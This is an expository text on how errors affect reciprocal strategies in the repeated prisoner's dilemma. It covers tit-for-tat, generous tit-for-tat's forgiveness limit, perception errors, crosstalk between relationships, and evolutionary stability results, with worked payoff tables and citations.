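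Two TFT players who sometimes err do no better in the long run than two players who choose at random every round, a comparison that *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also makes. A player who errs with probability ε behaves exactly like one who follows the rule with probability 1 − 2ε and tosses a coin with probability 2ε, since the coin gives the wrong move half the time. Each TFT move is then either a coin toss or a copy of an earlier move. In an endless game, every chain of copies traces back to a coin toss, so in the long run each move is as likely to be cooperation as defection.

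The cooperation rate of one half depends on both kinds of error being equally common. If intended refusals fail with probability kε, as in Sigmund's version, TFT becomes (1 − ε, kε) and two TFT players cooperate at the rate k/(1 + k). If refusals fail half as often as donations, the rate is 1/3. If refusals never fail, the rate is 0 because, as Sigmund explains, errors eventually lead both players to defect and no later error can undo this. This can take many rounds. With ε = 0.01 and k = 0, each player's chance of cooperating in round n is 0.99ⁿ, which is still 37% in round 100.

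### Why rare errors matter so much

The cooperation rate of two TFT players is 1 when ε = 0 and 1/2 when ε is even slightly above 0. The rate drops abruptly because TFT is at the corner of the unit square where the right-hand and bottom edges meet. Strategies on the right-hand edge just above TFT always return cooperation and sometimes forgive defection, so two such players end up always cooperating. Those on the bottom edge just to the left of TFT sometimes fail to return cooperation and never forgive defection, so two such players end up always defecting.

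Sigmund shows that all strategies on a straight line into the TFT corner have the same cooperation rate against themselves. The rate near the corner therefore depends on the direction of approach. If both kinds of error are equally common, they move TFT along the diagonal p + q = 1, where every strategy cooperates with itself half the time. Changing the ratio of the two error rates changes the direction, and therefore the cooperation rate.

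*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) calls a strategy a self-cooperator if its cooperation rate against itself approaches 1 as errors become vanishingly rare, and a self-defector if that rate approaches 0. TFT is neither, because its rate stays at 1/2.

The jump also requires an endless game. If both TFT players mean to cooperate in the first round, each player's chance of actually cooperating in round n is

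1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ / 2

With ε = 0.01, this is 99% in round 1, 91% in round 10 and 57% in round 100. If every round has a probability δ of being followed by another, the average over the whole game is

1/2 + (1 − δ)(1 − 2ε) / (2[1 − δ(1 − 2ε)])

The table shows this average for games of different expected lengths:

| Error rate ε | 6 rounds | 50 rounds | 1,000 rounds | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
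| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 95% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 75% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 58% | 50% | 50% |

The cooperation rate depends roughly on how many errors the two players make in a game. If they make m errors between them on average, and the error rate ε is small, the cooperation rate is about 1/2 + 1/(2(1 + m)). For example, an error rate of 0.01 over 50 rounds gives one error per game on average and a cooperation rate of about 75%. In a short game, the players often finish before anyone makes a mistake, and any retaliation that does begin can last only a few rounds.

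The cooperation rate approaches 1 if errors become rarer while the game's expected length stays fixed, but it approaches 1/2 if the game gets longer while the error rate stays fixed. Sigmund says that the two limits do not commute. A model of an endless game with no errors is therefore a poor guide to a very long game with a few errors.

*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a similar jump in a model of evolving populations. It uses an indicator of how much repetition favours cooperation, where smaller positive values mean more support. For deterministic reactive strategies, the indicator is 5 without errors and infinite at any positive error rate, which means that repetition no longer gives cooperation an advantage. When players can also use strategies with intermediate probabilities, the indicator rises gradually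 with the error rate.

### What different strategies earn against TFT

With ε = 0.01, a TFT player has q = 0.01 and r = 0.98. In the endless donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an opponent who cooperates at the rate s₁ earns 0.03 + 1.94·s₁ per round. The opponent makes errors too, so s₁ is 0.99 for ALLC and 0.01 for ALLD:

| Opponent's strategy | Opponent's cooperation rate | TFT player's cooperation rate | Opponent's payoff | TFT player's payoff |
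|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| TFT | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ALLD | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Errors lower an ALLC player's payoff against TFT only slightly because neither player's mistake starts a cycle of retaliation. If the TFT player defects by mistake, the ALLC player loses a benefit of 3 in that round but keeps cooperating, so the TFT player cooperates again in the next. If the ALLC player defects by mistake, it saves 1 but loses 3 when the TFT player retaliates once, a net loss of 2. Each error happens with probability ε per round, so ALLC earns about 2 − 5ε. By the same reasoning, ALLD earns about 5ε from mistaken donations and the responses to them. Putting the donation game's payoffs into the corrections that El Seidy and colleagues calculated gives the same two results.

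TFT still deters defection. A player who always defects against it earns almost nothing, and each extra unit of cooperation raises that player's own payoff by 1.94, compared with 2 without errors. Cooperating raises the player's payoff as long as 1 − 2ε is greater than c/b, which in this example means any error rate below 1/3.

But TFT is no longer a best response to itself. Suppose player 2 has just defected. If player 1 retaliates, it gains 1 in this round but lowers player 2's probability of cooperating in the next round by 0.98, for an expected loss of 2.94. Player 1 would do better to cooperate, whether or not player 2's defection was a mistake. This was also true without errors, but two TFT players then never had to respond to a defection. With errors they regularly do, and each time they retaliate, they lower their own expected payoff.

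TFT is not a Nash equilibrium because ALLC earns 1.95 against TFT, while TFT earns only 1.00 against itself. Making errors rarer does not help in the endless game, because as ε approaches 0, ALLC's payoff against TFT approaches 2 while TFT's payoff against itself remains at 1. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) accordingly call rules of the TFT family non-equilibrium strategies when discussing an experiment with noisy moves.

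Most other partner strategies are less fragile than TFT. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* reports that almost all of its partner strategies remain approximate Nash equilibria when errors are vanishingly rare, meaning that a player could gain very little by deviating. TFT is the exception among the reactive partners because it is the only one that never forgives a defection. With ε = 0.001, two players who each forgive one defection in ten cooperate in 99% of rounds.

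Errors lower TFT's score much less in the die-throwing game, which lasts six rounds on average, though retaliating is still a mistake. With ε = 0.01, two TFT players each expect 11.3 points, compared with 12 without errors. Against TFT, an ALLC player expects 11.7 points and an ALLD player expects 3.2.

### When players misread a move

A perception error can start the same cycle of retaliation. Suppose both TFT players cooperate, but player 2 misreads player 1's move as a defection. Player 2 defects in the next round, and player 1 copies that defection in the round after. The players then alternate defections as before, except that each now believes the other defected first.

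If players misread a move with probability ν, the strategy (p, q) becomes ((1 − ν)p + νq, (1 − ν)q + νp), and r is multiplied by 1 − 2ν. TFT becomes the same strategy as it does under equally frequent execution errors, so two TFT players again cooperate half the time. If both kinds of error occur, r is multiplied by both factors, and two TFT players still cooperate half the time.

For other reactive strategies, the two kinds of error can lead to different levels of cooperation. This table gives the long-run cooperation rate between two players with the same strategy, at an error rate of 1%:

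| Strategy | Execution errors | Perception errors |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC, (1, 1) | 99% | 100% |
| (1, 0.5) | 98% | 99% |
| TFT, (1, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| (0.5, 0) | 2% | 1% |
| ALLD, (0, 0) | 1% | 0% |

Execution errors move every strategy towards the centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2). Perception errors bring p and q closer together but leave their sum unchanged. Compared with equally frequent execution errors, perception errors lead players to cooperate more when p + q is greater than 1, less when it is less than 1, and equally when it is exactly 1, as it is for TFT.

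The payoffs against TFT also change slightly. With a 1% perception error rate and no execution errors, ALLC earns 1.97 against TFT and ALLD earns 0.03, because neither makes a wrong move. TFT still earns 1.00 against itself, so ALLC remains the better reply to TFT.

El Seidy and colleagues also consider players who misremember their own last move. These errors don't affect a reactive player, who ignores that move, but they do affect a player using win-stay, lose-shift. The kind of error can matter a lot for rules that use more information. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite TFT, in which a player accepts retaliation after defecting by mistake, recovers quickly from execution errors but is as vulnerable as TFT to perception errors.

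## How much forgiveness a reciprocal player can afford

A player who sometimes cooperates after a defection can end a cycle of retaliation, but one who forgives too often makes it profitable for the opponent to defect. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) forgives as often as a player can without creating that incentive.

### What forgiveness gains and what it costs

Suppose two players always mean to return cooperation and forgive a defection with probability q. After execution errors, their degree of reciprocity is r = (1 − 2ε)(1 − q). Each player actually defects with probability ε after the other cooperated, and with probability ε + r after the other defected. The long-run defection rate d therefore satisfies d = ε + r·d, which gives

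d = ε / (1 − r)

The factor 1/(1 − r) is the average number of defections caused by one mistaken defection, including the mistake itself. It equals 1 + r + r² + …, because the other player passes the defection on with probability r, the first player passes it back with probability r, and so on.

The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01 in the endless game. The last column shows 3r − 1, the amount an opponent gains by cooperating once more against this player.

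| Forgiveness q | r | Defections per mistake | Cooperation rate | Payoff to each | Opponent's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 0.98 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 8.5 | 91.5% | 1.83 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 98.0% | 1.96 | 0.47 |
| 0.66 (GTFT) | 0.33 | 1.5 | 98.5% | 1.97 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 98.8% | 1.98 | −0.41 |
| 1 (ALLC) | 0 | 1 | 99.0% | 1.98 | −1.00 |

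A little forgiveness achieves most of the benefit. Increasing q, the probability of forgiving a defection, from 0 to 0.1 raises the cooperation rate from 50% to 91.5%, while increasing it from 0.5 to 0.66 adds only half a percentage point. However, the opponent's advantage from cooperating shrinks linearly as q rises, and above 0.66 the opponent does better by defecting.

### The limit with errors and a finite game

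Cooperating with a reactive player pays when δ·r is greater than c/b. Substituting r = (1 − 2ε)(1 − q) and solving for q gives the most forgiveness that does not reward defection:

q = 1 − c / (b·δ·(1 − 2ε))

This is GTFT's probability of forgiving. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, give the same formula for an endless game, where δ drops out. Errors and short games both lower the limit on forgiveness because the reciprocal player's response may come out wrong or never come. That player then has to retaliate more often to deter defection.

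The formula gives a positive q only if δ(1 − 2ε) exceeds c/b, which is also the condition for cooperation to yield a higher payoff than defection against TFT. In an endless game, ε must therefore be below ½(1 − c/b), or 1/3 in the running example. In the die-throwing game, with δ = 5/6, it must be below 0.3.

For b = 3, c = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ near 1, the limit is q = 1 − 1/2.94, or about 0.66. With errors included, the player cooperates with probability 0.99 after cooperation and about 0.657 after defection, so the difference between them, r, is exactly 1/3. Wolfe and Plotkin describe the same strategy by these error-adjusted probabilities, as (1 − ε, 1 − c/b − ε). Between two GTFT players, each mistake results in an average of 1.5 defections, including the mistake itself. They therefore cooperate in 98.5% of rounds and earn 1.97 each per round, compared with 1.98 for two ALLC players.

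Since δ·r equals c/b for every GTFT player, the cooperation rate between two of them has a simple form:

1 − ε·b/(b − c)

When cooperation is barely worthwhile, a GTFT player can forgive only rarely. If b is only 1.1 times c, each mistake leads to 11 defections, and an error rate of 1% lowers cooperation to 89%.

This formula does not depend on the expected length of the game, provided both players mean to cooperate in the first round. In a shorter game, GTFT players forgive less, but the game is also more likely to end before the retaliation does, and the two effects cancel. In the die-throwing game with ε = 0.01, q falls to 0.59 and two GTFT players still cooperate 98.5% of the time. Each expects 11.8 points, compared with 11.3 for each of two TFT players.

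Perception errors lead to the same limit on q as execution errors, because they lower r by the same factor, but they reduce cooperation less. If each player misreads 1% of moves and makes no execution errors, two GTFT players cooperate in 99.5% of rounds. A player who mistakes cooperation for defection still cooperates about two times in three, so most misreadings have no effect.

### Molander's argument and games with other payoffs

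Molander had already argued in 1985 that a player could add some unconditional generosity to TFT without risking exploitation. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2018) reports that he compared the payoffs of pairs of strategies in an infinitely repeated game, without modeling how a population changes, and that he used mixed strategies instead of reactive ones. The difference between the two kinds of strategy matters little here, because a player who follows TFT but cooperates regardless in a random share q of rounds behaves exactly like the reactive strategy (1, q). Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund rediscovered the strategy in an evolutionary simulation published in 1992.

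For any prisoner's dilemma with T + S < 2R and rare errors, Molander's limit is the lower of the two limits on q that partners must respect without errors:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

The first term deters a player from defecting once and then returning to cooperation. The defection gains T − R in its own round. In the next round, the reciprocal player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and retaliation reduces the returning cooperator's payoff by R − S. The defection yields no net gain if T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), and solving for q gives the first term. A player who alternates between cooperation and defection repeats this deviation every two rounds. The second term deters steady defection.

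With Axelrod's payoffs, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. Against a player who forgave 40% of defections, a steady defector would earn 2.6 per round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but a player who alternated between cooperating and defecting would earn 3.1. The first term is stricter when T + S is greater than R + P, as it is here, and the second when T + S is smaller.

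### Why errors single out GTFT

Every strategy from TFT up to GTFT on the right-hand edge of the square is a cooperative equilibrium of the donation game when players make no errors, but only GTFT remains one when they do. To see why, suppose both players use the same reactive strategy in the endless game, and let r be its degree of reciprocity after errors.

If r is above c/b, the best reply is to cooperate as often as possible, and errors cap that rate at 1 − ε. A reciprocal player cannot reach this cap against another player with the same strategy, because it sometimes retaliates when the other defects by mistake. ALLC, which never retaliates, reaches the cap and so earns more. Therefore, no strategy with r above c/b is an equilibrium.

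If r is below c/b, the best reply is to cooperate as rarely as possible, at rate ε. Only ALLD players cooperate that rarely with each other, so ALLD is the only equilibrium below that threshold.

If r equals c/b, all replies earn the same, so every such strategy, called an equalizer, is an equilibrium. Two players using the same equalizer cooperate more often the higher their q is. Since q = p − c/b for equalizers, q is highest when p is at its maximum of 1 − ε. That strategy is GTFT, so GTFT is the most cooperative equilibrium in which both players use the same reactive strategy.

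Park and colleagues, who study games in which players take turns, explain why errors make the conditions for an equilibrium stricter. Without errors, all strategies that always return cooperation earn b − c against one another. With errors, these strategies differ in how quickly they restore cooperation and in how much they profit from the other player's mistakes.

Except for TFT, the other partner strategies remain approximate equilibria when errors are rare, because a player gains only (b·r − c)·ε·r/(1 − r) by switching to ALLC. With ε = 0.01, two players who forgive half of all defections earn 1.961 each, and a player who switched to ALLC would earn 1.965.

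Besides its higher payoff, GTFT has another advantage over the other equalizers: it always returns cooperation (p = 1). *Stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma*, a 1990 analysis of all reactive strategies in the infinitely repeated game, showed that a strategy can be stable against invasion only if it meets this condition, but does not treat the condition as sufficient.

### Indifferent opponents and misjudged payoffs

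GTFT is still an equalizer when players make errors. In the running example, every opponent earns 1.97 per round against it, but the GTFT player's own payoff depends heavily on the opponent:

| Opponent | Opponent's payoff | GTFT player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| GTFT | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| TFT | 1.97 | 1.93 |
| ALLD | 1.97 | −0.63 |

The GTFT player therefore bears the whole loss from the other player's defections. In Molander's argument, GTFT is safe from exploitation only in the sense that the opponent cannot earn more than it would by cooperating, which does not protect the GTFT player's own payoff.

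Seeing the GTFT player's move before choosing doesn't help the opponent either. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* proves that every memory-one equalizer also fixes the payoff of such an opponent. For reactive strategies in the discounted donation game, the paper's equalizer equations reduce to δ·r = c/b, the condition that defines GTFT's limit.

To set q exactly at the limit, a player has to know b/c, the error rate and the expected length of the game. The consequences of getting them wrong are lopsided. Suppose a player believes that b = 3 and forgives with probability 0.66, with c = 1 and ε = 0.01 as before:

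- If b is really 4, the player is stricter than necessary. Two such players earn 2.955 each, and the correct q would have brought them 2.960.
- If b is really 2, the player is too forgiving. Two such players earn 0.985 each, but a steady defector earns 1.31 against one of them and leaves that player with −0.64.

A player who ignores errors and uses the error-free value of 2/3 exceeds the limit. ALLD would then earn 1.99 per round against this player, slightly more than the 1.97 the player earns against a copy of itself. A cautious player would therefore choose a q somewhat below the limit. With q = 0.5, the player gives up only about 0.01 per round against a copy of itself, and the opponent gains 0.47 from each additional act of cooperation. Strictly speaking, two such players are no longer in equilibrium, because the best reply to either is ALLC, but ALLC does the player no harm.

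Wolfe and Plotkin show that cooperation can collapse in a population that becomes slightly too forgiving. Their players repeatedly adjust p and q in whichever direction most increases their own payoff. If all of them learn at the same speed and start with q a little above GTFT's, they provably never return to GTFT, and in simulations they end up at ALLD. When q is too high, the other players usually don't punish a defection, and when they do, they soon resume cooperating. Populations whose members learn at different speeds do recover.

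A population may also have no strategy exactly at the limit. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* point out that ALLD may be able to invade the available strategy closest to GTFT, in which case defectors can return.

In non-additive games, the effect of too much forgiveness depends on which of Molander's two limits the players exceed. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves analysed populations of ALLD, a strategy close to TFT and a generous strategy (1, q). With payoffs like Axelrod's and a q between 1/3 and 1/2, defectors can still disappear, but the generous players then share the population with the near-TFT players. In games where R + P is greater than T + S, the generous players die out if q is just above the limit on steady defection.

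### When one relationship affects another

The limit on q assumes that players keep their relationships separate. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, studied players who sometimes let one relationship affect another. Suppose Bob plays with both Alice and Charlie. Alice cooperated with Bob last time, but he now defects against her because Charlie has just defected against him. The model covers this case whether Bob confused the two players or is passing on the treatment he received.

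Each player has a separate memory of every partner and responds with a reactive strategy. In each interaction, with probability γ, the player instead responds to their most recent interaction, whoever it was with. This crosstalk can spread a defection from one pair of players to the next, whereas an execution error affects only the game in which it happens.

A single ALLD player eventually turns a whole group of TFT players into defectors at any positive rate of crosstalk, γ, in every kind of network that Reiter and colleagues studied. If the others forgive a third of defections, cooperation survives. With 16 players, b = 3 and c = 1, these forgiving players earn more on average than the lone defector up to γ = 0.41 when everyone plays with everyone else, and up to γ = 0.85 when they sit in a circle and play only with their two neighbours. The limit is higher in the circle because a player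 with only two partners has more often just played the current partner, and so responds to the right interaction more often.

Crosstalk makes some forgiveness necessary but also lowers the amount that players can afford. In the fully connected group of 16, the payoff equations of Reiter and colleagues put the highest q at which the lone defector does no better than the others at about 0.61 without crosstalk, 0.51 at γ = 0.2 and 0.33 at γ = 0.41. It starts below 2/3 because the forgiving players' average includes their losses to the defector. In a very large, fully connected group those losses become negligible, and the equations reduce to

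q = 1 − c / (b(1 − γ))

This is the GTFT formula with 1 − γ in place of 1 − 2ε. The defector benefits from crosstalk because other players have often just cooperated with someone else, so they cooperate with the defector too. Their response to the defector's own behaviour weakens by the factor 1 − γ, so they must forgive less to keep defection unprofitable.

Reiter and colleagues also looked for the q that gives the forgiving players the largest advantage over the defector. Without crosstalk, the best q is 0, which is TFT. As γ increases, the best q first rises, because a little forgiveness stops defection from spreading through the group. At higher γ, the best q falls again, because the players can no longer contain the spread and do better by limiting what the defector earns.

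Crosstalk affects a group differently when a player defects once by mistake than when a player always defects. If everyone always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection, crosstalk speeds up recovery from a single mistake, because players update their memories more often and each update either keeps cooperation going or gives them another chance to forgive.

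## Whether errors make reciprocity evolutionarily stable

GTFT remains an equilibrium when players make errors, but being an equilibrium doesn't always keep mutants from spreading through a population, because a mutant that earns the same payoff as the residents can still spread by chance. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter standard, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). If almost everyone uses an ESS, its users earn more than any mutant that is rare enough.

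Write π(A, B) for the payoff of strategy A against strategy B. A resident strategy S is an ESS if, for every mutant M, one of these conditions holds:

- π(M, S) < π(S, S), so the mutant earns less against residents than they earn against one another
- π(M, S) = π(S, S) and π(M, M) < π(S, M), so the two tie against residents, but the resident does better against the mutant

Rare mutants almost always meet residents, so their meetings with one another matter only when mutants and residents earn the same payoff against residents. A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare mutant can do better than it, although some may do equally well.

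### How neutral mutants open the way for others

TFT is not an ESS when players make no errors, because ALLC players earn the same as TFT players (12 points in the die-throwing game), so their share of the population can rise by chance. An ALLD mutant earns an average of 3 points against a TFT player and 18 against an ALLC player, so it does better than the TFT players once ALLC players make up more than 60% of the population.

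García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because ALLD cannot invade TFT until a neutral mutant has spread. How far defectors then spread depends on how many TFT players are left. If strategies grow in proportion to how far their payoffs exceed the average, a few defectors take over when ALLC players make up more than 90% of the population. When ALLC players make up between 60% and 90%, the defectors spread until ALLC players become scarce, and then die out.

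Populations can also leave defection in two steps. Suspicious TFT players, who open with defection, always defect against one another and against ALLD players, so they can drift into an ALLD population. García and van Veelen add a mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player's previous move. In the die-throwing game, this mutant loses 1 point in the first round against a suspicious TFT player but gains 9 points overall on average. Against an ALLD player it loses about 1.8 points on average, so it can invade once suspicious TFT players make up about 17% of the population.

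No pure strategy, meaning one without deliberate randomness, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game, as Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. Without errors, two players with the same pure strategy always produce the same sequence of moves. A mutant can make the same moves along that sequence and differ only after histories that never occur. It then earns exactly what the residents earn in every pairing, so neither condition of the definition above holds.

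Boyd and Lorberbaum thought their result cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about reciprocity. García and van Veelen later showed, in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), that neutral stability gives little protection either. When δ is large enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

### Responding well after every history

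Economists had met a similar problem with Nash equilibrium. It requires only that no player can gain by leaving the path of play, so it allows senseless behaviour after histories that never occur. Subgame perfection is stricter because it requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. Selten (1975) judged that this definition still left some difficulties and, in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, proposed a new test in which players may "tremble", or make mistakes, so that every available move has at least a tiny probability. An equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria in such games as the trembles become rarer.

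TFT is almost never subgame perfect. Suppose player 2 has just defected against a cooperating player 1. If both follow TFT, they take turns defecting, and player 1 expects (b − δc)/(1 − δ²). If player 1 forgives, both cooperate from then on and player 1 expects (b − c)/(1 − δ). In the die-throwing game, retaliating brings 7.1 points and forgiving brings 12. Retaliating is at least as good as forgiving only if δ ≤ c/b.

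Player 2 must also be willing to cooperate while player 1 retaliates. Cooperating costs c now and brings b in the next round. By defecting again, player 2 would start endless mutual defection and earn 0, so cooperating is worthwhile only if δ is at least c/b. TFT therefore meets both requirements only when δ is exactly c/b. In the running example, this value is 1/3, and the game lasts 1.5 rounds on average.

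Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the condition for TFT to be subgame perfect in any prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, it reduces to δ = c/b. The general condition also requires R + P = T + S, so with Axelrod's payoffs TFT is not subgame perfect at any δ. When the condition holds, every sequence of moves is a best response to TFT. GTFT's forgiveness limit is then zero, so GTFT is the same strategy as TFT. Kalai and colleagues call the equilibrium "accidental" because a small change in δ destroys it.

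They then proved that every deterministic reactive equilibrium except constant defection has this weakness. Their definition of a reactive strategy is broader than usual because it lets a player use the other's entire history. Suppose player 2 uses such a strategy and player 1 uses any deterministic strategy. If the pair stays subgame perfect while player 1's δ varies over some range, however narrow, both players must always defect.

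The proof compares two histories that differ only in player 2's own past moves. Player 2 ignores those moves, so player 1 faces the same opponent after both histories and must earn the same total payoff. If the totals are equal over a range of δ, the payoffs must be equal in every round. The four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma all differ, so the moves must also be the same. Player 2's moves therefore never affect later play, so player 2 has no reason to cooperate.

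This theorem does not cover GTFT, because GTFT involves chance. GTFT is subgame perfect because it is an equalizer, so any continuation is a best response to it after any history. But this, too, holds only for one exact value of δ.

### How mistakes can create stability

If every move can go wrong, every finite history has some chance of occurring, so a mutant that differs from the residents after some history will sometimes behave differently in an actual game. Robert Boyd used this fact in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) to show that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable. The strategy must be what Boyd calls a strong perfect equilibrium against itself. This means that it is the single best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, so any mutant loses payoff whenever it behaves differently.

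ALLD meets this condition for all values of b, c and δ. Suspicious TFT players can no longer drift into an ALLD population, because they respond to accidental cooperation by cooperating, which lowers their payoff by c and gains them nothing. With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, such a mutant earns 0.01 per round in the endless game and the residents earn 0.02. Boyd found that a modified version of TFT, later known as contrite TFT, also meets the condition. Mistakes can therefore stabilise defection as well as cooperation.

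The conclusion is more favourable to cooperation in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990), where any evolutionarily stable strategy in the prisoner's dilemma must produce full cooperation when no one makes a mistake. This result assumes that players do not discount the future, that strategies are not infinitely complex, and that errors are so rare that they matter only when two strategies would otherwise tie. It also relies on a weaker form of evolutionary stability, under which mutants may match the residents' payoff.

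Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, explains the idea with a strategy called ALT, using the same payoffs as the running example. Two ALT players both cooperate in one round and both defect in the next, for an average of 1 point per round. If either player breaks the pattern, ALT defects forever. Without errors, no mutant can do better against ALT, because leaving the pattern reduces its average payoff to 0. Players could use the same punishment to enforce a pattern in which they cooperate in only one round out of three, or one in a hundred. So without errors, a strategy can be stable in this weaker sense with almost no cooperation.

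When a mistake breaks the pattern, two ALT players earn nothing for the rest of the game. Maskin's mutant behaves like ALT until the pattern breaks. It then cooperates once as a signal, and keeps cooperating only if the other player did the same. The mutant spreads because its signal restores cooperation with other mutants, which earns it nearly 2 points per round. Against an ALT player, it loses points only in the round when it signals, and that loss is negligible in an endless game.

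The general proof extends this argument to any strategy that falls short of full cooperation. Bernergård (2010) outlines it in a summary with the same title as the original paper. The proof considers the history after which two players using the strategy do worst, which exists because the strategy has only finitely many states. If the players do not reach full cooperation after that history, a mutant could signal at that point and invade. A stable strategy must therefore return to cooperation from its worst position, and it must do at least as well from the start of the game. According to Bernergård, Fudenberg and Maskin meant their results to be suggestive rather than definitive.

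The size of the mutant group helps explain why ALLD is stable in Boyd's analysis but not in Fudenberg and Maskin's. With ε = 0.01 in the endless game, a TFT player loses about 0.01 per round by reciprocating an ALLD player's mistakes, but earns 1 against another TFT player. TFT players therefore earn more than ALLD players once they make up about 1% of the population, or about 0.1% with ε = 0.001. ALLD is strictly stable at any positive error rate, but the group needed to overturn it shrinks as errors become rarer.

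Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that a stable cooperative strategy exists. Maskin names win-stay, lose-shift as such a strategy for the payoffs of the running example. Like contrite TFT, it is not a reactive strategy.

### Why reactive cooperation stays exposed

No conditional reactive strategy can meet Boyd's condition. Suppose player 1 has just defected and player 2 is reactive. Player 2's next move depends only on player 1's defection, so player 1 faces the same future whether player 2 has just cooperated or defected. If player 1 has a single best move, it must be the same in both cases. A reactive strategy prescribes the same move in both cases only if it ignores the other player, which leaves ALLC and ALLD. Since ALLC is not a best response to itself, ALLD is the only strict reactive equilibrium. This argument does not depend on additive payoffs, so it applies to every prisoner's dilemma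 in which players make execution errors.

The table shows how this works out in the endless donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01. Each row gives the payoffs per round of three strategies against the same resident:

| Resident | Resident's payoff | ALLC's payoff | ALLD's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT, (1, 0) | 1.000 | 1.951 | 0.049 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.961 | 1.965 | 1.505 |
| GTFT, (1, 0.66) | 1.970 | 1.970 | 1.970 |
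| (1, 0.8) | 1.975 | 1.974 | 2.378 |
| ALLD, (0, 0) | 0.020 | −0.960 | 0.020 |

Without errors, ALLC and TFT earn the same payoff in a TFT population, so ALLC can spread only by random drift. Errors give ALLC a higher payoff than TFT, so selection favours its spread.

A cautious strategy such as (1, 0.5) keeps out ALLD, but ALLC's small advantage over it lets ALLC spread until it makes up about 48% of the population. ALLC stops there because (1, 0.5) players earn slightly more than ALLC players when most others are ALLC. When an ALLC player defects by mistake, a (1, 0.5) player sometimes withholds the next donation, which saves the cost, and the ALLC player does not punish this. But ALLD can already invade when ALLC players exceed about 32% of the population, so selection alone can make the population vulnerable to defectors.

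GTFT is an equalizer, so every mutant earns the same against GTFT as GTFT earns against itself. But two ALLD players who meet earn 0.02 each, while a GTFT player who meets an ALLD player earns −0.63. Once ALLD players are common enough to meet one another, they earn more on average than GTFT players. GTFT is therefore an equilibrium but is not neutrally stable.

### Simulated populations with and without errors

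To test whether indirect invasions move populations from one equilibrium to another, García and van Veelen simulated players who made no errors. They added 1 point to each payoff in the running example and set δ = 0.75. Each player's strategy was a finite automaton, a machine whose current state determines the next move and changes in response to the other player's moves. Mutations could add or delete a state, change the move in a state, or redirect a transition. The number of states was unlimited, so any finite automaton could eventually appear.

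García and van Veelen counted a population as settled on a strategy when at least 90% of its members used it. They checked whether that strategy was a Nash equilibrium by computing the best possible reply to it. Large populations spent almost all their time in Nash equilibria, but none of these lasted. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. As a result, populations cycled between cooperation and defection, and García and van Veelen concluded that more sophisticated strategies cannot prevent such collapses. In their view, the level of cooperation depends more on which mutants tend to appear.

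Errors should make neutral drift harder, since they leave fewer behavioural differences hidden. In *Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with errors*, Graser and van Veelen (2024) studied automata with execution errors, both mathematically and in simulations, and found that the strategies that evolved often still responded suboptimally to rare histories. Some histories arise only after several errors, so selection has few opportunities to act on how players respond to them.

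That selection can be very weak. Suppose ε = 0.01 and a mutant loses 2 points whenever one particular player errs twice in a row. This happens about once in 10,000 rounds, so the mutant loses about 0.0002 points per round, or 0.01% of the payoff from mutual cooperation. In a population of 1,000, chance easily outweighs this difference. Boyd's condition guarantees that a mutant does worse, but the loss may be too small to keep it out of a population of realistic size.

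Graser and van Veelen also found that as the error rate rises from zero, forgiveness and cooperation both increase at first and then decrease. A doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, *Mechanisms for the evolution of prosociality* (2024), likewise reports that execution errors tend to promote cooperative outcomes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the model of *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, mistakes make some conditionally cooperative strategies stable, but only if the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost is neither too low nor too high.

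Higher error rates can have the opposite effect. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, simulated automata that made both execution and perception errors. As errors became more likely, the automata that evolved were simpler, reciprocated cooperation less and tolerated fewer defections. This fits the falling side of Graser and van Veelen's curve, although misreading each other's moves could have reduced cooperation on its own.

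## Selection and learning in large populations

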